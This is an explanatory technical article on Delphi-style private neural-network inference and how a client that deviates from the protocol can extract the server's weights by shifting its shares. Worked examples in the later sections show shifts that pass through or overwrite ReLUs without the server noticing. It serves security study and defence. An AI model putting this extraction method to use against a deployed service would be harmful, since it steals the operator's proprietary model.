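# How a Deviating Client Can Recover Model Weights from Delphi-Style Private Inference

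## How a Delphi-style protocol evaluates a neural network

Private inference is a family of cryptographic techniques that let a client run a server's neural network on the client's own data, while hiding the data from the server and the network's weights from the client. *Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020), one of the best-known protocols of this kind, uses homomorphic encryption where the network multiplies by its weights and garbled circuits for the activation functions in between. Many later systems start from the same design.

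Delphi keeps both secrets as long as both parties are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol exactly and only try to learn from the messages they see. A year later, *MUSE* (Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2021) showed that a client that breaks the rules can recover the server's weights exactly by changing numbers that the protocol gives it to hold. Understanding the attack requires knowing which numbers those are, when the client gets them and what the server does with them afterwards.

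### What the two parties hide

A typical case for private inference is a home camera that recognises visitors, or a baby monitor that detects movement. The company has trained a network, and the customer has the pictures. If the customer uploads the pictures, the company sees inside the house. If the company puts the network on the device, the customer gets the weights, and the company can no longer charge for predictions. *GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) adds that a network trained on private records can reveal information about the people in those records. In private inference, the client should learn the prediction M(x) for its input x and nothing more about the weights, and the server should learn nothing about x.

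In Delphi, the client knows how many layers the network has and how large each one is, but not the numbers in the matrices. Chen and Khisti (2024) point out in *SECO* that the client learns the number and size of the layers because it has to generate random numbers to match the input of every linear layer. Gazelle, the system that Delphi improves on, also reveals the number and size of the layers, though it hides some details of the convolutions.

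Those matrices belong to the linear layers. A linear layer takes a vector v and returns Lv, where L is a matrix of weights. (Real layers usually add a constant vector, the bias, which most descriptions of Delphi leave out for simplicity.) A convolution, the standard operation in image networks, is a matrix-vector product too, with a matrix in which the same few weights recur in a regular pattern. The output of a linear layer is the pre-activation. An activation function then acts on each entry of it separately. The usual choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and the result is the input of the next linear layer. The network ends on a linear layer, so with two linear layers the whole computation is

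M(x) = L2 · ReLU(L1 · x).

The ReLU in the middle is what makes depth worth having. Take a network small enough to check by hand:

L1 = [[2, −1], [−3, 1]] and L2 = [[1, 2], [3, −1]].

Without the ReLU, the two layers would collapse into the single matrix L2·L1 = [[−4, 1], [9, −4]]. A client could then submit (1, 0) and (0, 1), read off the two columns, and learn the function exactly after two queries (a query is one complete run of the protocol). Srinivasan and colleagues observe more generally that a network without its non-linear layers is just a linear system. With the ReLU, the input (1, 0) gives (2, 6) instead of (−4, 9), and no single matrix reproduces the network on all inputs.

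The alternation between linear layers and ReLU also explains why Delphi needs two kinds of cryptography. Homomorphic encryption is well suited to addition and to multiplication by known numbers. ReLU needs a comparison, which requires Boolean logic, and *Towards Fast and Scalable Private Inference* (Mo, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single Boolean gate takes 75 to 600 milliseconds under homomorphic encryption. Garbled circuits are much faster for such logic but poorly suited to multiplying matrices. The number of multiplications in a linear layer grows with the square of the input size, as Juvekar and colleagues note, whereas a circuit for ReLU grows only in proportion to it.

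### The building blocks

**Arithmetic modulo p.** The protocol works with whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and every sum or product wraps around at p. The standard way to convert real-valued weights and pixels to whole numbers is fixed-point notation, which multiplies each value by a fixed power of two and rounds the result. With a factor of 8, 0.75 becomes 6. The prime must be large enough to hold the sums that build up inside a layer, and Juvekar and colleagues chose one of about 20 bits. Negative numbers go into the upper half of the range, as Ghodsi, Jha and colleagues (2021) describe for Delphi in *Circa*. For p = 101, the numbers 0 to 50 stand for themselves and 51 to 100 stand for −50 to −1, so −3 becomes 98.

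**Additive shares** split a hidden value between two parties. One share is a random number, and the other is chosen so that the two add up to the value modulo p. For example, 98 could be split into 19 and 79. Each share on its own is uniformly random and carries no information about the hidden value. The random number used to hide the value is called a mask. Shares suit linear layers because a party can add shares together, or multiply them by a number it knows, without contacting the other party.

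**Linearly homomorphic encryption** lets anyone combine Enc(a) and Enc(b) into Enc(a + b), and turn Enc(a) into Enc(ca) for a known number c, without the decryption key. These two operations are enough to compute a matrix-vector product. The client encrypts a vector v under its own key, and the server applies the rows of L to the ciphertext to produce an encryption of Lv that only the client can decrypt. Ciphertexts also contain some random noise, which decryption rounds away. Mo and colleagues report that homomorphic encryption is four to six orders of magnitude slower than ordinary arithmetic.

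In a garbled circuit, one party, the garbler, writes a function as a circuit of Boolean gates and picks two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. Labels are typically 128 bits long. For each gate, the garbler prepares a table with four rows, one for each combination of input bits, and encrypts the output label in each row under the two matching input labels. The other party, the evaluator, receives the tables and exactly one label per input wire. With these labels, the evaluator can decrypt one row of the first gate's table, which gives a label for the next gate, and so on to the end. The evaluator computes the whole function without learning any intermediate bit, because a label doesn't reveal whether it stands for 0 or 1.

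**Oblivious transfer.** Oblivious transfer lets the evaluator get the labels for its own input bits without revealing those bits to the garbler. It also keeps the evaluator from getting both labels for a wire, which would let it try several inputs. The sender provides two messages, m0 and m1, the receiver provides a bit b, and the receiver gets m_b. The sender does not learn b, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message. In Delphi the server garbles and the client evaluates, so the client gets its labels this way.

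### One layer, message by message

Delphi splits the work into a preprocessing phase, which the parties can run before the client has an input, and an online phase. The notation below follows the *DELPHI* talk slides by Lehmkuhl, Srinivasan and colleagues. Other descriptions write x − r and Lr − s instead of x + r and Lr + s, but the protocol works the same way.

Preprocessing for a linear layer L begins with the client, which picks a random mask r of the same length as the layer's input and sends Enc(r). The server picks a random mask s of its own, computes Enc(Lr + s) from the ciphertext, and sends that back. The client decrypts it and keeps

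y = Lr + s.

The client knows r, so without the mask s it would receive Lr and have one linear equation for every row of L. A few well-chosen values of r would then give it the whole matrix. Adding s makes y uniformly random from the client's point of view.

The server then sends the client a garbled circuit for the ReLUs that follow. The circuit has three inputs. The client already has two of them, y and a fresh mask r2 that will cover the activation, and it obtains the labels for their bits by oblivious transfer during preprocessing. The server can supply the third input only once there is data to process. The mask r2 also serves as r for the next linear layer, so the client sends Enc(r2) and receives an encryption of L2·r2 + s2, where s2 is a new server mask. None of these exchanges depends on the result of an earlier layer. Garimella, Ghodsi and colleagues (2022) use this independence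 in *Characterizing and Optimizing End-to-End Systems for Private Inference* to run the encrypted computation for all linear layers at the same time. Preprocessing can finish before the client has an input image, and it leaves the client with its masks, its y for every layer and the corresponding labels.

Once the client has its input x, it sends x + r. The server adds nothing secret of the client's to this. It multiplies by its own matrix and adds its own mask:

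z = L(x + r) + s = Lx + (Lr + s) = Lx + y.

This step uses no ciphertexts, so it runs at nearly the speed of ordinary inference and can use a graphics processor. The hidden pre-activation Lx equals z − y, where z is the server's share and −y is the client's. Neither party can compute Lx from its share alone.

The server sends the labels for the bits of z, and with these the client can finally evaluate the garbled circuit, which computes

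ReLU(z − y) + r2.

Ghodsi and colleagues describe the circuit's logic for the version that adds the two shares. The circuit adds the shares and subtracts p if the sum has overflowed, compares the result with p/2 to find its sign, selects either the value or zero, and applies the mask modulo p. Its output therefore depends on whichever y and r2 the client's labels encode.

Only the server may be able to read the circuit's result, because the client knows r2 and could subtract it to get the activation. As Garimella and colleagues describe it, the client obtains output labels and returns them to the server, which made the labels and can translate them into bits. *AESPA* (2022), a paper on more efficient activation functions, has a table of Delphi's messages in which a one-time pad hides the circuit's output on its way back. In both versions, the server learns ReLU(Lx) + r2, or x2 + r2 if x2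 denotes the input of the next layer.

The server is now in the same position as after the client's first online message, with x2 and r2 in place of x and r. It multiplies by L2, adds s2, and sends new labels, and the cycle repeats. No ReLU follows the last linear layer. Instead, the server sends its share of the output to the client in the clear, and the client subtracts its own y for that layer to get the prediction.

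To save time, Delphi can also replace some ReLUs with a quadratic function, which needs no garbled circuit. The rest of the protocol is unchanged. The attack in *MUSE* concerns the ReLU version.

Each query requires a lot of storage and computation. Garimella, Jha and colleagues (2021) stress in *CryptoNite* that a garbled circuit can be used for only one inference, so the parties must repeat the preprocessing for every new input. For ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, running on the small images in TinyImageNet, Mo and colleagues report that the client must store 41 gigabytes of garbled ReLUs for one query. The encrypted linear algebra for the same query took 1,080 seconds on their machines.

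### Gazelle's order of messages

Gazelle uses the same tools but does its encryption while the client is waiting for an answer. The client sends its encrypted input, Enc(x), and the server returns Enc(Lx + s). The client decrypts this to get y = Lx + s. A garbled circuit then takes y from the client and s from the server and computes ReLU(y − s). The client's share y therefore depends on the input x in Gazelle, whereas in Delphi it depends only on r, s and the weights.

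The two systems also differ in what happens after the ReLU. In Juvekar and colleagues' system, the server puts a new random number into the circuit, and the client receives the activation with that number added. The client encrypts this share and sends it to the server, which removes the random number inside the ciphertext and begins the next linear layer. In Delphi, the client supplies the mask and the server receives the masked activation, so after the first layer the client has no further vector to encrypt online.

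Lehmkuhl and colleagues compare Gazelle and Delphi on ResNet-32, a 32-layer image network. Gazelle needs about 600 megabytes of communication and 82 seconds per inference, all of it online. Delphi's online phase takes about 350 megabytes and 13 seconds, without replacing any ReLUs with quadratic functions. Most of the saving comes from moving the ciphertexts into preprocessing, so the total work does not fall by the same proportion.

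### An honest run with small numbers

Let p = 101, let the server hold the matrices L1 and L2 given earlier, and let the client's input be x = (1, 0). The client draws the masks r = (5, 7) and r2 = (4, 9), and the server draws s = (20, 30) for the first layer and s2 = (40, 10) for the second. The table shows the full run, with values written as negative numbers where that is easier to read.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value | Who knows it |
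|---|---|---|---|
| y = L1·r + s | (3, −8) + (20, 30) | (23, 22) | client |
| y2 = L2·r2 + s2 | (22, 3) + (40, 10) | (62, 13) | client |
| x + r | (1, 0) + (5, 7) | (6, 7) | both |
| z = L1·(x + r) + s | (5, −11) + (20, 30) | (25, 19) | server |
| Pre-activation z − y | (25, 19) − (23, 22) | (2, −3) | neither |
| Activation ReLU(z − y) | negative entry becomes 0 | (2, 0) | neither |
| Masked activation | (2, 0) + (4, 9) | (6, 9) | server |
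| z2 = L2·(6, 9) + s2 | (24, 9) + (40, 10) | (64, 19) | server, then both |
| Output z2 − y2 | (64, 19) − (62, 13) | (2, 6) | client |

The first two rows belong to preprocessing and the rest to the online phase. For the second entry of the pre-activation, the server's share is 19 and the client's is −22, which is 79 modulo p. These are the same shares as in the additive sharing example above, and they add up to 98, which represents −3. Because 98 is larger than p/2, the circuit sets the value to zero before the mask is applied.

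The server sees (6, 7) and (6, 9), which are x and the activation, each hidden by a mask it does not know. Any other input could have produced the same (6, 7) with a different r.

The client cannot determine the lower left weight of L1, which is −3. The input (1, 0) picks out the first column of L1, so this weight is the second entry of the pre-activation. Suppose the weight were −40 instead and the server had drawn s = (20, 13). Then L1·r would be (3, −193), and y would be (23, −180), which modulo 101 is again (23, 22). The ReLU would turn the pre-activation (2, −40) into (2, 0) as before, and the client would get the same output, (2, 6). The labels it receives for z are random strings in both cases. Because the server draws s uniformly, the client has no reason to think either case more likely, and the same holds for every other weight from −50 to 0 in that position.

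## What a semi-honest security proof promises

In the example run, the client could not tell a weight of −3 from one of −40, because the numbers it received were equally likely in both cases. A security proof extends this reasoning to every weight and every message. The standard technique is simulation, which *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) describes as comparing the real protocol with an ideal world that is secure by definition.

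Under a simulation-based definition, the messages teach the client nothing beyond what it is entitled to know if it could have generated them all by itself from that knowledge. This is more precise than requiring that the client learn nothing about the weights, which is impossible because the client is supposed to get the prediction M(x), and M(x) depends on the weights. The client may also know some things in advance, for instance that the company started from a publicly available network. Lindell raises the same difficulty for encryption, where an attacker who already knows that a message is in English has not learned this from the ciphertext.

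### Semi-honest security

A definition of security starts with the function that the parties want to compute. Here that function takes M from the server and x from the client, and gives M(x) to the client alone. The client's view of a run consists of its input, its random choices and every message it receives. Applied to this function, Lindell's definition requires an efficient program S, called the simulator, such that for every network M and every input x

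S(x, M(x)) ≈ view(x, M).

The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing, even if the test is given M and x. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n as the security parameter n (roughly, the key length) grows. The simulator gets only x, M(x) and the layer sizes, which Delphi does not hide. There must also be a simulator that reproduces the server's view from M alone, and the protocol must give the correct prediction.

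Comparing views alone is not enough for functions that involve chance. Lindell's example is a protocol that should give each party its own random sample from a combined list, but gives both parties the same sample. Each view meets the simpler definition by itself, yet each party knows what the other received. The general definition therefore compares the view together with both parties' outputs. A network's prediction does not involve chance, so the simpler definition is enough here.

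The view on the right-hand side belongs to a client that follows the protocol exactly, and the definition requires nothing for any other client. Lindell calls this a "very weak adversary model". It excludes even a party that chooses its random numbers non-randomly, and such a party can completely break some natural protocols.

### Security against a deviating client

A deviating client, which cryptographers usually call malicious, may send any message at any step. The definition above is not well defined for such a client, because the client may ignore x and use another input, and it is then unclear which prediction the simulator should receive.

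Lindell's definition for this case uses an ideal service, a trusted third party that nobody can corrupt. The server sends M to the service. The client sends any input x′ of the right length, whatever its original input was, and gets back M(x′). It can also abort the run. A protocol is secure if for every efficient client strategy A there is an efficient simulator S, which talks only to the ideal service, such that for every M and x

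ideal(S, M, x) ≈ real(A, M, x).

Each side contains the attacker's output and the honest party's output. The attacker can output everything it has seen, so S can learn from the ideal service whatever A learns from a real run. S usually does this by running A internally and working out from A's messages which input A is effectively using.

*SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition for private inference called client-malicious security. It keeps the semi-honest definition for the server. For the client, it requires a simulator that can reproduce any malicious client's view just by submitting inputs and receiving predictions.

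| | Semi-honest client | Deviating client |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the requirement | There is an S such that for all M and x … | For every A there is an S such that for all M and x … |
| Client behaviour covered | The one program that the protocol prescribes | Every efficient program |
| What the simulator gets | x and M(x) | The program A, the client's original input x, and the prediction for an input that S chooses |
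| What it must reproduce | The view of a client that follows the protocol | Whatever A outputs, together with the server's output |

### A simulator for Delphi's client

Lehmkuhl and colleagues claim semi-honest, simulation-based security for Delphi. The sequence of messages shows how a simulator for the client can work. For the network with two linear layers, it takes x and M(x) and does the following:

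1. It draws the client's random choices, including the key and the masks r and r2, in the same way as the client would.
2. It draws random vectors y and y2, encrypts them under the client's key, and uses the results in place of the server's ciphertexts. The real y and y2 are just as random, because the server adds a fresh mask to each. The ciphertexts must also have circuit privacy, meaning that they reveal nothing about the server's computation beyond the decrypted result.
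3. It makes a fake garbled circuit for the ReLUs, with one label for every input wire. Known techniques can do this from the circuit's output alone. Here the client sees the output only as random labels or under a one-time pad, so the simulator does not need to know the activation.
4. It writes the server's last message as M(x) + y2, so that the client gets M(x) when it subtracts y2.

In the example, the simulator is given x = (1, 0) and M(x) = (2, 6). It might draw y = (50, 3) and y2 = (17, 88), which makes the last message (19, 94). In the real run, these three vectors were (23, 22), (62, 13) and (64, 19). In both cases the last message minus y2 is (2, 6), and every choice of y and y2 is equally likely. The simulator never used L1 or L2, so an honest client cannot learn anything about them from the messages it receives beyond what it could infer from the prediction.

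Proofs for larger systems combine such pieces. In *EncFormer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove semi-honest security for a hybrid protocol that runs transformers, the type of network behind language models. The protocol is a sequence of encrypted computations, interactive computations on shares, and conversions between the two. Each step has its own simulator, and the simulator for the whole protocol runs these in order. The proof then replaces the real messages with simulated ones, one step at a time. No efficient test can detect any single replacement, and there are few enough replacements that no efficient test can detect their combined effect.

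Delphi's simulator relies on the client's honesty in step 4. It writes M(x) + y2 because the real server's last message has this value when both parties follow the protocol. The message has this value only if the client feeds the garbled circuit the same y that it decrypted and the same r2 that it encrypted. Delphi does not check this. The client chooses the bits for which it requests labels, and oblivious transfer hides those bits from the server.

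Suppose in the example run the client requests labels for (23, 17) instead of (23, 22). The circuit now applies the ReLU to (25, 19) − (23, 17) = (2, 2) instead of the honest run's (2, −3). The server follows the protocol as usual, and the client gets L2·(2, 2) = (6, 4) instead of (2, 6). The simulator would still have produced (2, 6).

A better simulator might conceivably get around this by sending a different input to the ideal service. To see that none can, swap the two rows of L1 and the two columns of L2:

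L1′ = [[−3, 1], [2, −1]] and L2′ = [[2, 1], [−1, 3]].

This only swaps the two values in the middle of the network, so the predictions stay the same for every input. Suppose the client again uses x = (1, 0) and lowers the second entry of y by 5. The pre-activation changes from (−3, 2) to (−3, 7), and the client gets L2′·(0, 7) = (7, 21). The ideal service gives the same answers for both networks, so a simulator that queries only this service must behave the same way for both. The real client gets (6, 4) from one network and (7, 21) from the other. No simulator can match both results, however many predictions it requests, so Delphi is not secure against a deviating client.

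The altered run computes L2·ReLU(L1·x + d) with d = (0, 5), which the client chose and the server never saw. A secret addition like this to a hidden value is called a shift. The client can add another shift after the ReLU by changing r2. The ideal service computes only L2·ReLU(L1·x) and does not accept d as an input.

The pair (6, 4) is also the correct prediction for an ordinary input, (−4, −10), on the original network. But the client would need to know L1 to work out that input from d, and it got (6, 4) from the altered run without knowing L1. Lindell discusses the same problem when he explains why a deviating party has to send its input to the ideal service explicitly. An input that would explain the result may exist but be hard to find, or be easy to find only for someone who already knows the other party's secret.

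*SEEK* (2022) describes a model extraction attack on hybrid protocols. Because these protocols assume semi-honest participants, a malicious client can secretly shift the network's internal features and observe the effect on the output.

### Protocols that fail after one deviation

The semi-honest definition does not limit what a client can learn by deviating from the protocol. Suppose Delphi had an extra rule that the server replies with all its weights if the client sends the message "send model". An honest client never sends this message, so its view is unchanged and the same simulator still works. The modified protocol is therefore as secure as Delphi under the semi-honest definition. It fails the definition for deviating clients, because a client that sends the message can output all the weights, and no simulator can, in general, recover them from predictions.

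Protocols designed in good faith, without such a contrived rule, can have the same problem. Lindell proves that a simple oblivious transfer protocol has semi-honest security, then shows how to break it. The sender has two bits and picks a function that is easy to compute but that only the sender can invert. The receiver sends two numbers. It computes one by applying the function to a random value, so it knows that number's inverse. It picks the other directly, without knowing its inverse. The sender inverts both numbers and uses each result to hide one of its bits. The receiver can uncover only the bit hidden with the inverse it knows.

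A cheating receiver makes both numbers by applying the function, so it knows both inverses and learns both bits. The sender cannot detect this, because numbers made either way look the same. If Delphi used an oblivious transfer like this one, a deviating client could get both labels for each of its input wires and evaluate the garbled circuit on several inputs.

*PrivDNN* (2026), a framework that encrypts only part of a network, gives an example even closer to the "send model" rule. The client holds encrypted weights, and the server decrypts values the client sends. A malicious client could send the encrypted weights and get the whole model back in plaintext. The paper proposes additional server-side obfuscation to prevent this.

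Some tasks become trivial when everyone is semi-honest. In one of Lindell's examples, two parties want to toss a fair coin over a network. One of them can toss the coin alone and report the result, because by assumption it will not lie.

### Unusual inputs and repeated queries

Some uncooperative behaviour leaves the promise intact. A client may submit random noise, or pixel values that no camera would produce. In Delphi it sends x′ + r instead of x + r, and all later steps then compute M(x′). The ideal service would accept x′ too, so even the definition for deviating clients allows this input substitution. To exclude certain inputs, the server has to build a check into the function, for example by making it return an error for pixel values above 255.

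The function also determines what counts as an input. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) describes a system in which the client enters a hidden state, the vector that a transformer layer produces, instead of a sequence of words. A malicious client could enter a hidden state that no text produces and potentially learn something about the weights. This is an ordinary input substitution if the ideal service accepts any vector, but an attack if it accepts only vectors that come from text. The paper uses the stricter definition and adds cryptographic commitments and proofs to the protocol, which aborts if a proof fails. It also changes the ideal function and the simulator to match.

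A perfect protocol does not prevent black-box extraction either, in which the client recovers weights from chosen inputs and final outputs alone. Two queries were enough to recover the full matrix of the small example network without its ReLU, and the same queries to the ideal service would also reveal it. Simulation only ensures that the protocol reveals no more than the predictions do. *HE-MAN* (2023), a system for inference on encrypted data, puts model extraction outside its scope. A server operator worried about extraction has to use other measures, such as limiting the number of queries or returning less detailed predictions.

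According to Lindell, a protocol that satisfies either definition stays secure when the parties run it repeatedly, as long as each run ends before the next begins. After 100 queries, a client of a client-malicious protocol knows at most what it could have learned from 100 predictions. An attack on Delphi should be judged against what a client could learn from the same number of predictions. Xu and colleagues report that the attack in *MUSE* needs far fewer queries than the best black-box methods, so the additional information must come from the protocol.

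### Why designers still assume semi-honest clients

The main argument for the semi-honest model is that it requires less computation and communication. *MUSE* introduced client-malicious security for private inference along with its attack, but according to Xu and colleagues, its secure protocol requires at least 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi. Delphi's requirements are already high, so a 15-fold increase can make an application impractical.

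Semi-honest protocols are easier to design and prove secure, because the simulator knows exactly what the other party will do. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, using one as a template often makes it easier to construct a protocol that is secure against malicious parties. In some settings, the semi-honest guarantee is enough. Lindell mentions parties that essentially trust each other but want to ensure that no record of their data ends up elsewhere. Two hospitals with a joint research agreement could be an example.

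The assumption is much harder to justify for the clients of a commercial service. *MUSE* argues, as Xu and colleagues summarise it, that a reputable organisation usually maintains the server, but there may be thousands of clients, and they can be anyone. One dishonest client is enough to extract the weights, and a home camera company's client could be a competitor that wants to copy the network or a customer who wants to stop paying for predictions. The company can distribute an app that follows the protocol, but the app runs on the client's device, where the client can modify it. The company also cannot rely on catching cheaters afterwards, because the masked activation that the server received in the altered run above looked as random as any other.

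These objections justify assuming a semi-honest server more than a semi-honest client, which is why client-malicious security drops that assumption only for the client. Most designs still assume that both parties are semi-honest. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does so for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each input, and notes that many earlier works use the same setting. EncFormer (Zhu and colleagues) and *PrivDNN* also make this assumption, though *PrivDNN* warns that it "could be too strong for real-world adoption".

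*General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (Yang, Liu and Yao, 2026) adopts the semi-honest model "following prior work", and one of its algorithms has almost the same structure as Delphi's linear layer. In both, the client ends up with a share of the layer's output that it is supposed to pass unchanged to the next step.

In *OptiPrime*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (September 2026) call the honest-but-curious (semi-honest) model the standard one in earlier hybrid frameworks. Their system speeds up such frameworks with specialised hardware and a new way of arranging data in ciphertexts. It adds no new kinds of messages, and they conclude that it keeps the underlying framework's privacy guarantees, so the client learns only the prescribed output. Those guarantees still depend on the client following the protocol.

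## How altered shares change the hidden values

A Delphi-style protocol relies on the client to pass on its share y of each pre-activation and its mask r2 for each activation without changing them. By changing them, the client can add any numbers to the input and output of every ReLU. With the right pair of numbers, it can switch a ReLU off or replace the ReLU's output with a value it chooses.

### Two shifts for every neuron

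Let u be the hidden pre-activation Lx, so that the server's share is z = u + y. In an honest run, the garbled circuit gives the server ReLU(z − y) + r2.

Suppose the client requests labels for y − d instead of y. The circuit then computes

z − (y − d) = u + y − y + d = u + d

and applies the ReLU to u + d. The client has known y since preprocessing and picks d itself, so it can shift u without knowing anything about u.

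The mask allows a second shift. The client encrypted r2 during preprocessing, and in return it got y2 = L2·r2 + s2 for the next linear layer. If it enters r2 + e into the circuit, the server receives ReLU(u + d) + e + r2. The server multiplies by L2 and adds s2 as usual:

z2 = L2·(ReLU(u + d) + e + r2) + s2 = L2·(ReLU(u + d) + e) + y2.

Subtracting y2 removes only the mask that the client encrypted, so e remains in the hidden value. The next layer then takes ReLU(u + d) + e as its input instead of the real activation. The client could get the same result by encrypting r2 − e and entering r2, because only the difference between the two numbers matters.

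Together, the shifts replace ReLU(u) with

ReLU(u + d) + e.

d and e are vectors with one entry per neuron (a neuron is one entry of a layer's output). The ReLU acts on each entry separately, so the client can treat each neuron differently, and it can do so at every ReLU layer in the network. In the altered run that Delphi's simulator could not reproduce, d = (0, 5) and e = (0, 0).

In Delphi, the client requests its labels during preprocessing, so it must choose all the shifts for a query before the online phase begins. This is a mild restriction, since the client already knows y and r2 by then and can choose new shifts for the next query. *SEEK* describes the same two shifts for Gazelle's order of messages, where the client can make both online. The client alters its share before the circuit runs, then alters the returned masked activation before encrypting it for the server.

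### Pass-through and overwriting

Two choices of d and e are especially useful to an attacker. Let c be a number large enough that u + c is not negative. With d = c and e = −c, the ReLU has nothing to cut off, and the second shift undoes the first:

ReLU(u + c) − c = u + c − c = u.

The attack by Srinivasan and colleagues uses pass-through. The client shifts its share to make the value positive before the non-linear layer, then undoes the shift afterward, which removes the non-linearity from the network.

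Overwriting uses the other half of the ReLU. With d = −c and c at least as large as u, the ReLU returns zero, and e = v puts any chosen value in its place:

ReLU(u − c) + v = 0 + v = v.

The next layer then receives v, whatever the client's input and the earlier weights were.

In the example run, the server's share is z = (25, 19), and the client holds y = (23, 22) and r2 = (4, 9). For pass-through with c = 10, the client enters (13, 12) in place of y and (−6, −1) in place of r2. Modulo 101, the second pair is (95, 100). The circuit computes (25, 19) − (13, 12) = (12, 7). The ReLU leaves this unchanged, and the circuit then adds (−6, −1). The server receives (6, 6), which equals (2, −3) + (4, 9), so the ReLU has not set the −3 to 0.

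The table compares this run with the honest one, with a run that overwrites both neurons, and with one that sets the first neuron to zero and passes the second through. All four use the same x, masks and weights.

| Run | Client enters for y | Client enters for r2 | Value before the ReLU | Server receives | Hidden input to L2 | Client's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (23, 22) | (4, 9) | (2, −3) | (6, 9) | (2, 0) | (2, 6) |
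| Pass-through | (13, 12) | (−6, −1) | (12, 7) | (6, 6) | (2, −3) | (−4, 9) |
| Overwriting with (5, −2) | (33, 32) | (9, 7) | (−8, −13) | (9, 7) | (5, −2) | (1, 17) |
| One of each | (33, 12) | (4, −1) | (−8, 7) | (4, 6) | (0, −3) | (−6, 3) |

The pass-through output, (−4, 9), is the first column of L2·L1, so the client has queried the two-layer network as if it had no ReLU. In the overwriting run, the output (1, 17) equals L2·(5, −2) and does not depend on the first layer. The last run isolates a single hidden neuron, which separates its effect on the output from the other neuron's. These are the operations the client needs to recover the weights layer by layer.

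### How large the shift has to be

The client doesn't know u, so it needs a c that works for every value u might take. Arithmetic modulo p limits c from above as well as from below. For p = 101, where 51 to 100 stand for negative numbers, pass-through needs u + c to lie between 0 and 50, and overwriting needs u − c to lie between −50 and 0. If u is known to lie between −B and B, both conditions become

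B ≤ c ≤ (p − 1)/2 − B.

Such a c exists if B is at most (p − 1)/4. For p = 101, c = 25 works for every entry of u from −25 to 25. In the example, c = 10 was enough because the entries of u were only 2 and −3.

Outside this range, the client gets a wrong value. If c is 10 and u is −20, the shift is too small. The sum is still negative, so the ReLU returns zero and the next layer receives −10 instead of −20. A shift that is too large also fails. If c is 40 and u is 20, the sum of 60 wraps around to −41, so the ReLU returns zero and the next layer receives −40 instead of 20. Overwriting with c = 40 fails for u = −20, because −60 wraps around to 41 and the next layer receives v + 41.

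These limits do little to protect a real network. The operator must choose p large enough that honest pre-activations don't wrap around, so they already lie between −(p − 1)/2 and (p − 1)/2. If the operator has left one spare bit, they lie within half that range, and the client can use c ≈ p/4 without knowing the weights. For a prime of about 20 bits, like Gazelle's, c would be around 260,000. If there is no spare bit, the client can make u smaller by submitting a smaller input or, in later layers, by overwriting the preceding activations with small values. This doesn't shrink the layer's bias, but the bias is only one term of u.

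The client can also test its choice of c by repeating a query with a different value. Any two values in the permitted range give the same output, so if the output changes, at least one of them was outside the range.

### Rounding between layers

The example leaves out truncation, a step used in fixed-point arithmetic. Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scale factors. With a factor of 8, a weight of 0.75 becomes 6 and an activation of 2 becomes 16. Their product is 96, which represents 1.5 with a factor of 64. To return to a factor of 8, a protocol truncates the product by dividing it by 8 and dropping any remainder, which gives 12. Without truncation, the scale would grow at every layer until the numbers no longer fitted below p.

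If the circuit truncates after the ReLU and before adding the mask, it computes

⌊ReLU(u + d)/8⌋ + r2 + e,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The first shift now uses the finer scale and the second the coarser one. For pass-through, the client chooses a c that is a multiple of 8 and sets d = c and e = −c/8. Take u = −43 and c = 80, with a larger prime than 101. The circuit gets 37, truncation turns this into 4, and subtracting 10 leaves −6. This is −43/8 = −5.375, rounded down. If a protocol truncates at another point, the client has to match its shifts to the scale in use there.

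Pass-through thus loses the last few bits of u, as the honest network does for positive values. The client can avoid this by choosing values that make u a multiple of 8. For example, an activation of 1 is stored as 8, so it multiplies a stored weight by 8, and truncation then recovers the stored weight exactly. Overwriting loses no bits, because v enters after the truncation.

### Why the server notices nothing

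In the pass-through run, the server received (6, 6) instead of (6, 9). An honest client with the mask (4, 6) would also have produced (6, 6) from the correct activation (2, 0). The server doesn't know the mask, and every mask is equally likely. For any fixed u, d and e, the sum ReLU(u + d) + e + r2 takes each value modulo p for exactly one r2, so it is uniformly random whether or not the client shifted anything.

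The cryptography that keeps an honest client's picture private also hides both shifts from the server. The server could detect the second shift by comparing the r2 in the ciphertext with the r2 that the client entered into the circuit, but encryption hides one value and oblivious transfer hides the other. To detect the first shift, the server would have to know y = Lr + s, which requires r. *SEEK* attributes this concealment to semantic security, the property that a ciphertext reveals nothing about its contents.

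The garbled circuit cannot detect the client's deviation either, because it runs correctly on the inputs it gets and the client returns genuine labels. Srinivasan and colleagues note that garbled circuits already protect the online phase against a malicious client. They find the gap earlier, in the oblivious transfer, which cannot check that the client's input matches what the client received before. Xu and colleagues list the correctness of this input among the problems a garbled-circuit protocol must solve in this setting, because later layers build on the circuit's output.

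The server does not receive the prediction, so it cannot detect a nonsensical result. It also cannot check for suspicious activations, because they are masked. A pass-through run can send a negative number into the next layer, which an ordinary ReLU never does, but the mask hides the whole value, including its sign.

### Additive attacks on other protocols

Cryptographers had studied this kind of tampering before anyone applied it to Delphi. In *Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation* (2014), Genkin, Ishai and colleagues examined arithmetic circuits, which consist of additions and multiplications over a finite field such as the integers modulo p. Wires carry values from one operation to the next. In an additive attack, the attacker chooses a number to add to the value on each wire, without seeing that value. In a Boolean circuit, where each wire carries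 one bit, adding 1 flips the bit.

They showed that in several simple semi-honest protocols, any cheating strategy amounts to an attack of this kind. One is the BGW protocol, which needs an honest majority of parties. Others are variants of the GMW protocol, which tolerates any number of dishonest parties given an ideal oblivious transfer or an arithmetic version of it. In the arithmetic version, one party supplies a and b, and the other supplies x and learns ax + b. The result also helps with defence, because the parties can run the same protocol on a circuit that also computes tags for its own values.

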